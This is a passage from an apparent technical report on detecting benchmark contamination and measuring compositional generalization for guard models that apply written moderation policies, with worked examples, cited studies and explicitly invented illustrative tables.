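Benchmark questions are mostly self-contained, whereas a policy may have ten or more rules, only one of which may have leaked. Suppose a test policy and a training policy each have ten rules, each rule has ten 3-word sequences, and the policies have only one rule in common. They share 10 of 190 distinct sequences, so *J* is about 0.05 even though a tenth of the test policy appears word for word in training. Embedding whole policies has a similar weakness, because one vector represents all ten rules.

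The remedy is to split every policy into rules and compare individual rules. Most decontamination tools instead cut texts into windows of fixed length. A 512-byte window, used in an NVIDIA pipeline described below, would hold about six rules as short as the one on medicines. Splitting by rule takes a little more work but keeps the surrounding rules from hiding a leaked one.

A rule extracted on its own can lose part of its meaning. If rule 2 bans weapons and rule 9 exempts licensed dealers, rule 2 alone looks like a duplicate of a flat ban on weapons. Each extracted rule should include the definitions and exceptions it depends on.

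The developer can then record the share of each test policy's rules that have a duplicate in the training data. A policy with three duplicated rules out of ten needs different treatment from one with all ten duplicated. If all ten rules have duplicates but the duplicates come from different training policies, the test policy is a recombination and may still fairly test whether the model can apply the rules together.

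### Behavioural duplicates

Two rules can be behavioural duplicates even if they look so different that a judge may hesitate to match them. For example, "Do not list anything that a shop may not sell to a 17-year-old" refers to the law, while "Do not list alcohol, tobacco, knives, fireworks or lottery tickets" names the goods. If those are nearly all the goods with an age limit of 18 in Attic's country, the two rules give the same verdict on almost every listing. A model trained on one has then practised nearly everything that a test on the other requires.

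The way to find out is to apply both rules to the same messages. Take a probe set of *n* messages, decide every message under *p* and again under *q*, and compute the share of differing verdicts:

*d*(*p*, *q*) = (number of probes *x* with *f*(*p*, *x*) ≠ *f*(*q*, *x*)) / *n*

The result depends heavily on the probes. Say the developer uses 300 ordinary listings and another 300 written to lie close to the rules' boundaries:

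| Pair of rules | Differing verdicts, 300 ordinary listings | Differing verdicts, 300 boundary listings |
|---|---|---|
| Age limit and list of goods | 0 | 6 |
| Medicines rule and its reversed exception | 0 | 75 |

The six differences in the upper row all concern lighter refills, which have an age limit but are missing from the list. These rules differ on 2% of the boundary listings, so most developers would call them duplicates. The medicines rule and its reversed exception differ on a quarter of the boundary listings and are clearly not duplicates. Ordinary listings alone would have shown no difference in either case, because hardly anybody lists prescription medicines with a pharmacist's approval. If 300 probes show no differences, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate of difference is below about 1%.

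A small *d* can also come from rules that rarely forbid anything. If two unrelated rules each forbid 20 messages out of 1,000, with none in common, *d* is only 4%. It is safer to compare the rules only on messages that at least one of them forbids. In this example there are 40 such messages, and the rules differ on all of them. This comparison uses Jaccard similarity again, applied to the sets of forbidden messages.

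The verdicts contain errors. If a labeller makes independent mistakes on 3% of items, two passes under the same rule will disagree on 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 5.8% of them. Labelling the probes twice under one rule measures this baseline disagreement, and only a *d* above it counts as a difference. A strong general model can do most of the labelling, with people checking a sample. The guard model under test should not label the probes, because a guard that ignores the policy text would make every pair look like duplicates.

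The developer can label the probe set once for each rule and then compare the resulting lists of verdicts. For 100 test rules, 5,000 training rules and 600 probes, this takes about 3 million short verdicts, while testing each of the 500,000 pairs separately would take 600 million. Unlike the judge, this comparison doesn't depend on a shortlist, so it can find a duplicate that the embedding model placed far away. But it can miss a difference between two rules if no shared probe falls near the boundary where they differ, so any match needs a second round with probes written for that pair.

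### How much an undetected paraphrase can raise a score

The most direct evidence comes from *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), which examines how often reworded test items occur in training data and how they affect scores. The paper covers programming problems and logic puzzles, but the same questions apply to policies.

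They used Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public. They embedded all of its post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 GB of text. For each test problem they took up to 100 candidates from the 0.1% of training items with the highest cosine similarity, and a Gemini model sorted the pairs. These are the main types, with rough counterparts for policies:

| Type | Relation of training item to test item | Semantic duplicate? | Counterpart for policies |
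|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nearly the same words | Yes | A copied policy |
| Equivalent | Same task in other words | Yes | A paraphrased policy |
| Subset | The test task is a part or special case of the training task | Yes | A training policy that includes all the test policy's rules |
| Superset | The training task covers only part of the test task | No | A training policy with three of the test policy's ten rules |
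| Unrelated | Different tasks | No | Different rules |

For policies, the "subset" type should mean that the training policy has the same rules as the test policy plus others, not that one of its rules is broader. A program that solves the general problem also solves the special case, but a broader ban does not give the same verdicts as a narrower one. For example, a pistol violates a "no weapons" rule but not a "no knives" rule.

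Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate in the training data, as did 75.9% of the competition problems from CodeForces. The single closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, so checking only that match would have missed most of the problems that had duplicates. Both CodeForces figures are probably low, because the judge missed 30.4% of the pairs that people had marked as CodeForces subsets. None of the standard decontamination methods that the researchers reproduced removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed duplicate pairs.

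To measure the effect on scores, the researchers split each benchmark in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the seen items). They then tested it on the original items of both halves. MuSR here consists of 250 murder mysteries. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Fine-tuning data | MuSR, seen | MuSR, unseen | MBPP, seen | MBPP, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | – | 46.4 |
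| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.8 | 86.2 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| Similar items, not duplicates | – | 68.6 | – | 48.8 |

The semantic duplicates of the mysteries kept the logic but told a new story, and training on them raised accuracy about as much as training on exact copies did. Accuracy also rose on the half of the mysteries that had no duplicates in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow generalization if it extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Accuracy hardly changed on another set of detective puzzles, but this is weak evidence of shallow generalization because Olmo 3 scores near chance on that set. Training on MBPP duplicates did raise accuracy on another programming benchmark, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic grid puzzles,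 and one set of them lowered the score by more than 8 points.

A further experiment used fewer duplicates, with four of each seen mystery in 10,000 training examples, to match the rate at which MBPP duplicates occur in the corpus. Three models trained on this data scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen mysteries than the same models trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of that difference arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse during training. Because 125 mysteries were duplicated at once, duplicates made up 5% of the training data, which is a lot for a general model. A guard model's training set, built from many variants of a few policies, could easily contain a higher share.

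*When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) simulated leakage and also found that rewording gave almost no protection. Mistral-7B scored 28.7% on a sample of TruthfulQA questions without leakage and 97.6% after training on exact copies. When the training and test items were paraphrases of each other, it scored 24.9% without leakage and 97.1% with it. Training on other questions from the same benchmark raised the score by 59 points on TruthfulQA but by only 7 on the general-knowledge test MMLU.

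The gain on unseen items is the most awkward of these results for a policy benchmark, because deleting the leaked items may not correct the score. Suppose a developer finds 20 leaked policies in a test of 100 and reports the score on the other 80. If policies behave like the murder mysteries, training on the leaked 20 has raised that score too. The clean solution is to remove the duplicates from the training data and train again. If that is too expensive, the developer can use a second test from another source to check whether the gain extends beyond the benchmark.

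### NVIDIA's pipeline and its planted duplicates

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two open models, describes a complete search of post-training data against 30 benchmarks. Each training sample goes through four stages:

1. The program reduces the sample to its problem statement and strips text templates that recur across the dataset.
2. It compares the sample with every benchmark question, using 8- and 13-word n-grams and embeddings of overlapping 512-byte windows. It shortlists the top 20 matches per question by combined score, plus the top two by each measure.
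3. Claude Opus 4.6 judges the shortlisted pairs with a cosine of at least 0.75 or an n-gram overlap of at least 0.5. It labels the relationship and rates from 0 to 4 how important removal is.
4. The program removes the sample if any pair has a contaminating label and a rating of 3 or 4.

The search removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the post-training data, but these samples matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions. The share of benchmark questions matched is the more useful number to report.

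NVIDIA also measured how much the pipeline misses. The team altered every question in Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks for agents in a command line) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) in 13 ways, from random typing errors to paraphrase, translation and abstraction, at four strengths. It used unaltered questions from other benchmarks in the same fields as distractors. The judge found 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions and 79.1% of the GPQA ones, and wrongly flagged one of the 12,763 distractors. On Terminal-Bench, n-gram overlap alone found 26.3% and embeddings alone found 61.2%.

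Recall varied with the type of alteration, here for all three signals together:

| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Paraphrase | 97.2 | 93.2 |
| Translation | 94.7 | 79.4 |
| Abstraction | 73.6 | 65.0 |
| Words deleted | 67.1 | 55.3 |

Some of the missed items had changed too much to be traced to their source, so recall on real duplicates may be higher than measured. Short questions were harder to recover than long ones, and a single policy rule is even shorter, so paraphrased rules may be even harder to recover.

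Two features of the pipeline would need to change for policies. NVIDIA's distractors are different questions on similar subjects, so the near-perfect false-positive count doesn't measure how the judge would treat a rule whose exception has been reversed. Under NVIDIA's prompt, any pair solved by the same method with different numbers also counts as contamination, so a training rule with a 10 cm blade limit would contaminate a test rule with a 5 cm limit. That definition is reasonable for a test meant to contain new rules, but a test of moved thresholds needs the old limit in training, and removing it would invalidate the test.

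### Validating a detector and choosing a cut-off

A developer can repeat NVIDIA's check on a smaller scale with rules by paraphrasing each of 200 test rules, planting the paraphrases among 5,000 training rules, and counting how many the detector finds. The model that writes the paraphrases should not be the one that judges them, since it might recognise its own phrasing. The paraphrases also need checking. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) describes an experiment on reading-comprehension questions that limited each paraphrase's word overlap with the original and used two models to confirm that the meaning was intact. Only 138 of 200 paraphrases passed. If a paraphrase drops an exception and nobody checks it, the developer would count a miss even though the detector was right to ignore it.

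The same plants help to choose the cosine cut-off for the shortlist. Suppose the judge recognises 95% of the paraphrases that reach it:

| Cut-off | Paraphrases shortlisted, out of 200 | Pairs for the judge | Final recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 84 | 300 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 162 | 2,100 | 77% |
| 0.70 | 192 | 14,000 | 91% |
| 0.60 | 198 | 90,000 | 94% |

In this invented case, 0.70 is a sensible choice. Lowering it to 0.60 would gain three points of recall but require more than six times as many calls to the judge. The number won't carry over to another embedding model. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the useful range for theirs was 0.5 to 0.6, while Weerawardhena and colleagues chose 0.75 to 0.8.

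The developer should also plant rules that look like duplicates but aren't, such as 100 copies of existing rules with an exception reversed or a limit changed. These should reach the judge, and the judge should label them as distinct. If it labels 20 of them as duplicates, the pipeline will delete a fifth of the training rules that best teach a model to read exceptions.

The developer can also use recall to estimate how many leaked policies remain after filtering. If a fifth of the test policies have leaked, and the developer drops the leaked ones that a detector with 79.1% recall finds, about 5% of the remaining policies will be leaked. This assumes that real leaks resemble the planted ones, which nobody can fully check. For example, a community dataset may contain paraphrases that the developer's model would never produce.

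Any cut-off also turns a gradual property into a yes or no. A plot avoids this. For each test policy, find its highest similarity to any training policy, and plot the guard model's accuracy on the policy against that number. The base model belongs on the same plot, because policies that resemble many others may simply be easier. With 100 invented test policies in four groups, the figures might look like this:

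| Similarity to nearest training policy | Policies | Accuracy before guard training (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 30 | 68 | 74 | 6 |
| 0.50–0.69 | 40 | 70 | 79 | 9 |
| 0.70–0.84 | 20 | 71 | 88 | 17 |
| 0.85 and above | 10 | 72 | 94 | 22 |

The average gain over all 100 policies is 11 points, but it is only 6 for the policies least like anything in training. A company with unusual policies should expect a gain closer to 6 points. A gain that rises with similarity to the training data doesn't prove leakage, since practice on one harm can also teach a model skills that apply to a related one. Evaluators can mark on the plot which of the similar policies are duplicates and which require different verdicts from their nearest neighbours. If accuracy is high on the duplicates and drops on the policies that require different verdicts, the model is probably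 reusing old verdicts.

### When the training data are closed

Everything above requires access to the training data. An outside evaluator who has none must probe the model or control the test.

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) introduces a probe called CoDeC. It measures how confidently a model predicts a text, first alone and then preceded by other texts from the same dataset. Confidence tends to rise if the dataset is unfamiliar, because the extra texts show its style and vocabulary. A model trained on the dataset learns little from them, and they may interfere with what it memorised, so its confidence can fall. NVIDIA uses CoDeC alongside its search of the data.

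The probe has three weaknesses when the texts are policies. It assesses a dataset as a whole and does not identify the leaked policy. It also responds to style, so it could mistake new test policies for training data if they came from the same drafting pipeline as the training set. Finally, developers often train a guard model to predict only the verdict, with the policy as input. This trains the model to apply the policy but not to predict its text, so a measure of text confidence may not detect that the policy was in the training data.

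A probe that finds nothing may just be too weak. Shihab and colleagues work out how many test items an audit needs. Let *α* be the share of items that leaked, and *e* the difference between the probe's average readings on seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. To detect leakage 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the audit needs roughly

*m* ≈ (2.486 / (*α* *e*))²

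independent items. With *e* = 0.5 and a tenth of the items leaked, *m* is about 2,500. A benchmark with 100 policies could detect leakage only if about half of them had leaked, and adding more messages under each policy would not help much, since the policies are the independent items. The formula is only a rough guide: when the researchers tried the small sample sizes it prescribed, it failed in all nine of the cases that had passed their checks. Estimating *e* also takes comparable sets of texts that the model has and has not seen, which outsiders rarely have. They cite a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 contamination audits reached the right conclusion.

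Another audit needs only the model's answers. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models delete parts of 100 multiple-choice questions, reword the rest and add noise. Several models scored higher on the damaged questions than on the intact ones, although damaged questions should not be easier. The researchers read this as a sign that the fragments had triggered memories of the benchmark. But the scores might also have risen because several rewritten versions of a question can complement one another, or because a few lucky answers can noticeably change the score in a sample of 100. The method also works poorly for policies, because deleting an exception changes the correct verdict. Removing the whole policy is a cleaner experiment, though it tests whether the model uses the policy, not where it learned the answer.

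These probes can support a suspicion that a model was trained on a similar policy, but *MiST* (2026), a paper on training models for cybersecurity, correctly states that black-box tests cannot replace removing overlapping text from the training data. An evaluator without access to that data has more control over the test policies than over what the model was trained on.

Private policies that have never been published cannot have leaked verbatim before their first use. They can still be behavioural duplicates of public ones, so the evaluator should run them through the steps above against a large collection of public policies. They also become less secret with use, because every test through a provider's interface sends them to the provider, whose terms may allow it to keep them. Replacing some of the policies after each round limits this exposure but makes scores from different rounds harder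 to compare. Readers also have no way to check the quality of policies they can't see.

Policies written after the training cut-off can be public, so others can check the verdicts. But the published cut-off often refers to pretraining, and the provider may have collected policies for post-training months later. A model that the provider updates without notice has no fixed cut-off. A language model used to draft the new policies may also reproduce old rules in new wording. The evaluator should record the model version and the test date, and compare each new rule with earlier public ones.

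Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting results on a control benchmark from the same field alongside the main one. For a closed guard model, the main test could be a public policy benchmark, and the control could be a private set of policies on the same harms, written by someone else. If a new version of the model gains 12 points on the public set and 2 on the private one, leakage is a likely explanation, but the private policies may also be harder or leave less room for improvement. The control is useful only if the earlier version already scores well above chance on it.

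## Testing new combinations of familiar harm categories

A test policy can be new to a model even if every part of it appeared in training. For example, a guard model may have trained on rules about knives and rules about teenagers, but never on a rule about teenagers with knives. To test whether the model can apply such a rule, the evaluator first has to decide how to divide policies into parts.

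### Describing a policy by its parts

Five parts describe most rules: the subject, the audience, the kind of request, any exception and any threshold. Suppose the six trading sites add a shopping assistant, and the guard model checks what people ask of it. Some of its rules might break down like this:

| Rule | Subject | Audience | Kind of request | Exception | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
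| "Do not help anyone buy a knife with a blade over 10 cm" | Knives | Everyone | Practical help | None | Blade length |
| "Do not explain to teenagers how to pay outside the site" | Outside payment | Teenagers | Explanation | None | None |
| "Do not help teenagers buy knives unless a parent has approved the order" | Knives | Teenagers | Practical help | Approval | None |

The threshold column records what the limit measures, but not the number. If every number counted as a separate part, lowering the blade limit to 5 cm would add a new part, even though it only changes a threshold.

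A recombination is a new combination of parts that all occur in training. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, add the condition that the ways of joining the parts must also occur in training. If no training policy contains an "unless", the third rule above requires an operation that was absent from training, even if its subject and audience are familiar. Whether a test policy requires a new operation therefore depends on the model's training history. Some of AdaGuard's training policies, for instance, fuse two categories, so a fused test policy requires an operation that it was already trained on. A policy written in fictional concepts, like those at the hardest level of *SafePyramid*, is not a recombination, because its parts are new.

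### Sixteen combinations for training and eight for the test

The developer still has four families in training: knives (the weapons family), home addresses, counterfeits and outside payment. With three audiences (teenagers, adult members and dealers) and two kinds of request (explanation and practical help), there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations. Each stands for one rule, such as "Do not give dealers practical help with counterfeits". The developer trains on 16 and withholds these eight:

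| | Teenagers | Adult members | Dealers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives | Help | Explanation | – |
| Home addresses | – | Help | Explanation |
| Counterfeits | Explanation | – | Help |
| Outside payment | Help | Explanation | – |

A dash means that both kinds of request stay in training. In the 16 training rules, every subject occurs 4 times, teenagers and adult members 5 times each, dealers 6 times, and each kind of request 8 times. Since every part occurs in training, all eight test rules are recombinations of familiar parts.

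The withheld combinations are only mildly new, because the model has seen every pair of their parts together in training. For example, it has seen knives paired with teenagers, because the developer withholds the rule on help with knives for teenagers but keeps the rule on explanations about them. A stricter split withholds the rules on both help and explanations for four pairs: knives with teenagers, home addresses with adult members, counterfeits with dealers, and outside payment with teenagers. Every part still occurs at least 4 times in training, but no training rule connects knives with teenagers.

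The permitted test messages should be near misses that each differ from the rule in one part. If the rule forbids helping teenagers with knives, and every permitted message is about something harmless, a guard can score perfectly by flagging any mention of a knife. Near misses for this rule would be an adult who wants help with a knife, a teenager who wants an explanation about knives, and a teenager who wants help with a home address. A guard that ignores the audience will flag the adult's request and pass the other two, so its errors show which part it ignored.

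A developer working with real policies can rarely balance their parts as evenly as in a grid of combinations. For questions written by people, *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) uses a weaker requirement, that every part appears at least once in training. This is a sensible minimum, but one occurrence may be too few for a model to learn a part, so the results should include the count for the rarest part.

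### Atom and compound divergence

The familiarity of the parts and the novelty of their combinations are both matters of degree. The usual measures come from *Measuring Compositional Generalization* by Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), who worked on translating English questions into database queries. They call the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. In their view, a good test has the same distribution of atoms as the training data and a distribution of compounds that is as different as possible.

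Let *p*ₖ be the share of item *k* in training and *q*ₖ its share in the test. Keysers and colleagues measure the similarity of the two distributions with the Chernoff coefficient:

*C*(*α*) = Σₖ *p*ₖᵅ *q*ₖ¹⁻ᵅ

*C* is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have no item in common. The atom divergence is 1 − *C*(0.5), computed over atoms, and the compound divergence is 1 − *C*(0.1), computed over compounds. Because *α* is small for compounds, whether a compound appears in training matters more than how often it appears. A compound half as common in training as in the test loses only 7% of its contribution to *C*, while one absent from training loses all of it.

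For the first split above, the 16 training rules contain 48 occurrences of parts and the eight test rules contain 24. Subjects and kinds of request have the same shares in both, and contribute 1/3 each. Audiences differ slightly and contribute

2√(5/48 × 3/24) + √(6/48 × 2/24) = 0.330

The sum is 0.997, so the atom divergence is 0.003, well under the 0.02 limit that Keysers and colleagues set for their own splits.

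For compounds, the developer has to choose which combinations to count. Pairs are a common choice: *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) uses pairs of verbs and nouns that describe actions in kitchen videos, and accepts a split if its atom divergence is below 0.02 and its compound divergence above 0.6. The two splits of the 24 rules compare as follows:

| Split | Atom divergence | Compound divergence, pairs | Compound divergence, whole rules |
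|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair seen in training | 0.003 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Four pairs withheld | 0.011 | 0.34 | 1 |

In the second split, the withheld pairs make up a third of all pairs in the test and contribute nothing to *C*, so the divergence is close to a third. Counting whole rules as the compounds gives a divergence of 1 for both splits, because no test rule occurs in training, and this hides the difference between them. A reported compound divergence is therefore hard to interpret unless the report states which compounds were counted.

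With many more atoms to combine, Keysers and colleagues reached compound divergences of about 0.7 at an atom divergence of 0.02. A small Transformer trained from scratch scored 98.5% on a random test set but only 17.9% on these splits. Fu and Liu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the same three splits and averaged 81.1%, or 83.9% after a round of reinforcement learning. Some of the improvement may come from the model having seen the dataset in pretraining, since it had been public for years, but a high compound divergence clearly no longer implies failure.

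High compound divergence may not even imply difficulty. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, kept the test fixed and added variety to the training data. In one experiment, a small model had seen phrases like "a cat on a mat" only as the object of a sentence, and had to interpret them as the subject. It got 1.7% right. Accuracy rose to 73.3% as the researchers added adjectives, relative clauses, plurals and tenses to the training sentences, and to 92.4% when they also added two invented kinds of phrase. In a second set of experiments, with simple navigation commands, accuracy and compound divergence rose together.

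Compound divergence rises both when the test moves away from the training data and when the training data become more varied than the test. Only the first makes the task harder. If a test covers four subjects, a guard trained on rules about 40 subjects, including those four, would show higher divergence than a guard trained on the four alone, but would probably combine parts better. It helps to report, alongside the divergence, how many different subjects, audiences and kinds of request the training rules contain, and to compare divergences only between splits where those numbers are similar.

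### Counting the parts seen together

A simpler grade looks at each test case separately and counts the values it shares with the most similar training case. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, turn this count into a ladder of difficulty. With three parts per rule, it has four rungs:

| Values shared with the nearest training case | Name of the rung |
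|---|---|
| 3 | In-distribution |
| 2 | Entangled recombination |
| 1 | Disentangled recombination |
| 0 | Extrapolation |

"Entangled" refers to a shortcut that a model can still take on that rung. The model may have learned "help for teenagers" as a single concept, without separating the audience from the kind of request. It can still handle a new rule on help for teenagers with knives if it has seen help for teenagers with something else. When the nearest training case shares only one value with the new rule, the model has no such pair to reuse and has to handle each part separately.

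The count of shared values should follow the coverage check and can't replace it, because a rule can share values with a training rule and still contain a new concept. For example, a rule against helping teenagers with tethered goods shares two values with a training rule on teenagers, but its subject, tethered goods, is new.

In both splits above, every test rule shares two values with some training rule. To reach the next rung, the developer has to withhold a rule and every rule that differs from it in only one part. If that rule covers help with knives for teenagers, six more rules have to be withheld with it. The eighth test rule can cover explanations about outside payment for adult members. The compound divergence over pairs is then 0.38, little more than before, but the atom divergence rises sharply to 0.099, because knives occur in half of the test rules and only two of the 16 training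 rules. A poor score could therefore mean that the model has had too few training examples about knives. A grid with more subjects and audiences reduces this problem. The eight test rules also need separate scores by rung, because one is on the lower rung and seven are on the higher.

Camposampiero and colleagues tested the ladder by training more than 5,000 vision models on images of objects with known properties such as size, shape and colour. No model generalized when the test values were absent from training, nearly all were perfect in-distribution, and in between, accuracy mostly rose with the number of shared values. Accuracy may well change less from rung to rung for a pretrained language model that reads policies. The researchers also found that earlier papers used the term "compositional generalization" for tests on different rungs, some with one shared value and others with all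 but one. A claim that a guard handles new combinations therefore needs to state which rung was tested.

### Familiar phrases about unfamiliar targets

*Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to content moderation. It started from PLEAD, a dataset of posts in which annotators marked the phrases relevant to a hate speech policy, such as the target, a threat or a dehumanising comparison. In real posts, certain insults usually appear with certain groups, so a model can learn to recognise a threat only when its usual target is next to it.

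To break the link, the researchers generated about 364,000 synthetic posts, called U-PLEAD, in which each expression appears equally often with each target. They then trained Gemma-2-9B to mark threats, on either dataset. F1 scores are in per cent:

| Training data | Tested on PLEAD | Tested on U-PLEAD |
|---|---|---|
| PLEAD | 73.8 | 56.6 |
| U-PLEAD | 73.0 | 76.1 |

The model trained on real posts lost 17 points on the synthetic test, even though its training data contained every phrase in the test. Most of its errors were missed threats. For example, it marked "should be shot" in one post but not in a post about Indigenous Australians. The artificial style of the test posts may account for some of the loss, but probably not much, because the model trained on synthetic posts lost only 3 points when tested on real ones.

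Calabrese and colleagues also built TARGET, a benchmark of eight tests that controls whether the targets, the harmful expressions or both are new. Each test includes some kind of phrase absent from U-PLEAD, so TARGET tests more than recombination. When U-PLEAD posts replaced three quarters of the real training posts, Gemma's score for marking phrases and their roles rose from 23.0% to 45.0%, but its score for classifying whole posts rose only from 46.9% to 50.3%. Label errors limit the second score, since an expert found the correct class label on only 76% of a sample. After the balanced training, models that classify a post by the phrases they find did worse than before on the two tests that contain only non-hateful posts, because they flagged more phrases.

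### EMBGuard's overlap audit

Few papers check how much of a held-out set is made of familiar parts. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) does this for EMBGuard, a guard model for household robots that uses an image and a proposed action to decide whether the action is risky. Watering a plant, for instance, is safe unless a power strip lies under the pot. The model's seven types of risk are built in, so the familiar parts belong to the content and not to a written policy, but the same audit would work for policies.

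The researchers compared a held-out set of 563 samples with the training data in three ways. They listed the objects in each scene. They reduced each action to a template, so that "Pick up the phone" became "Pick up [object]". And they compared descriptions of the hazard and the action together, using the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings:

| Compared with training | Result for the held-out set |
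|---|---|
| Objects | 80.34% occur in training at least once |
| Action templates | 52.90% are identical; 95.65% match at a cosine of 0.85 |
| Hazard and action together | 10.20% match at a cosine of 0.85 |

Nearly all the actions and most of the objects in the held-out samples are familiar from training, but close matches for the whole situation are rare, so these samples mostly test recombination. The way the dataset was made also suggests this. People and GPT-5.1 wrote all its scenarios, for both the training and held-out samples, from 24 patterns, such as something flammable near an open flame. About a fifth of the objects never occur in training, so an evaluator who wanted a strict recombination test would score the scenes with those objects separately.

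The third row depends heavily on the cut-off. At a cosine similarity of 0.75, 47.76% of the samples have a match in training, and at 0.60, 93.06% do. Choi and colleagues use the strictest cut-off to conclude that the vast majority of test scenarios are new hazard patterns. Some of the pairs between 0.60 and 0.85 probably describe the same hazard in different words, while others share only a setting, such as a kitchen.

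On the held-out set, the 4-billion-parameter EMBGuard judged 71.2% of the samples correctly, compared with 58.3% for the Qwen model it was built from. On a second test, which used 329 photographs of real rooms with scenarios written independently of the training data, EMBGuard scored 54.3% and the Qwen model 47.3%. Close hazard matches are about as rare in the second test (9.02%) as in the held-out set, yet the gain from training shrinks from 13 points to 7. Text similarity between hazards evidently doesn't explain the smaller gain, which may be due to the change from generated images to photographs or to less familiar actions, only 30.38% of which have an identical template in the training data.

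The dataset also includes near misses. Some keep the hazard but change the action to a harmless one, such as moving the power strip, while others keep the action but remove the hazard. Gemini 2.5 Pro called 83.3% of the benign scenes risky, a tendency that would have raised its score on a test with only dangerous scenes.

### Co-occurring violations and changing rules in GMP

*GMP* combines familiar harms both within posts and within rules. Its first task has 1,400 posts and 12 labels, such as insult, religion and drug abuse, and the model must name every label that applies to each post. Of the 980 posts that break a rule, 81% have more than one label, partly because the researchers merged shorter texts.

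Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 on micro-F1, which pools all the labels and so mostly reflects the common ones, and 0.54 on macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight. The researchers attribute the gap to a failure to spot rarer harms that accompany common ones. But a model that is poor at recognising drug abuse would produce the same gap even if drug abuse always occurred alone. An evaluator can distinguish between these explanations by comparing how often the model finds a label when it appears alone and when it appears with others. GMP has 187 posts with a single label, too few to make this comparison for its rarest labels.

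The second task describes each harm as a pair of an action (hate, insult, prejudice, discrimination or immoral behaviour) and one of ten scopes, such as gender, religion or profession. Each of four rule sets forbids certain pairs and permits everything else, and models judge the same 2,000 posts under each set. For example, the rules for an esports chat forbid insults about gender but permit most other insults, while the rules for shopping reviews forbid all insults.

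GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules, meaning that about half of the posts it flagged in the esports chat were permitted. *GMP* suggests that offensive-sounding words override the rule, which may be true, but precision also falls when fewer posts are forbidden. Going by the labels on the posts, the esports rules forbid at most a quarter of them, and the shopping rules about 30% or more. A hypothetical guard that catches 80% of forbidden posts and wrongly flags 20% of permitted ones under both sets of rules would have a precision of 0.73 if 40% of the posts were forbidden and 0.50 if 20% were. Its precision would drop about as much as GPT-4.1's did, even though it applied both sets of rules equally well, so the precision figures alone can't show that GPT-4.1 was worse at applying the esports rules.

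The same setting can raise scores on one task and lower them on the other. Turning on DeepSeek-v3.1's reasoning mode lowered its macro-F1 on the first task from 0.57 to 0.47, but raised its average F1 under changing rules from 0.60 to 0.65. For GLM-4.5, reasoning lowered both scores. DeepSeek-v3.1 was also one of the three models that labelled the posts, which may have helped its scores.

GMP doesn't establish recombination as defined above, because nobody outside the companies knows which combinations were in the tested models' training data. A developer could use GMP to test recombination by training a guard model on some action–scope pairs and testing it on others. The common pairs have enough posts for this, with 591 for general insults and 176 for insults about gender, but the rare pairs don't, and hate based on socioeconomic class has only one post.

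### When someone else would cut the parts differently

All of these measures depend on how someone chose to divide the examples into parts. Keysers and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the choice of atoms and compounds, but they could design the rules that generated their data, and policies have no such underlying grammar. A colleague of the developer might reasonably treat counterfeits and outside payment as one subject, fraud. Help with counterfeits for dealers then counts as "fraud, dealers, help", which training already covers through the rule on outside payment. Under this scheme, four of the eight test rules in each split are no longer new.

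Results from language tasks suggest that such choices can change conclusions about models. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) measures how similarly different tests of compositional generalization rank models. It finds almost no agreement (0.02) between two splits of the same set of navigation commands, one built to maximise compound divergence and one that withholds the phrase "turn left".

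The best reply is to repeat the analysis under a second decomposition. Two people cut the policies into parts without consulting each other, and before anyone has seen a score. One might work from the policy texts and the other from a file of past moderation decisions, so that they don't simply copy the same headings. No new training run is needed, only a second sorting of the same results. For the first split, with 50 messages per rule, the results might be:

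| Test rules | New under the developer's scheme | New under the colleague's scheme | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four on knives and home addresses | Yes | Yes | 74 |
| Four on counterfeits and outside payment | Yes | No | 88 |

Suppose this invented guard scores 90% on new messages under the 16 training rules. On new combinations, it scores 81% under the developer's scheme, a loss of 9 points, and 74% under the colleague's, a loss of about 16. Both schemes support the claim that the guard is less accurate on new combinations, but the size of the loss depends on the scheme. If the guard had instead scored 88% on the four rules about knives and home addresses and 74% on the other four, the colleague would have found almost no loss, and the claim would have depended on the developer's decision to keep counterfeits and outside payment separate.

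Knives and home addresses may also just be harder subjects. The base model's scores on the same test would show whether they are. Two people from the same company may agree because they learned the same categories at work. A second scheme from an outside moderator or lawyer is a stronger check.

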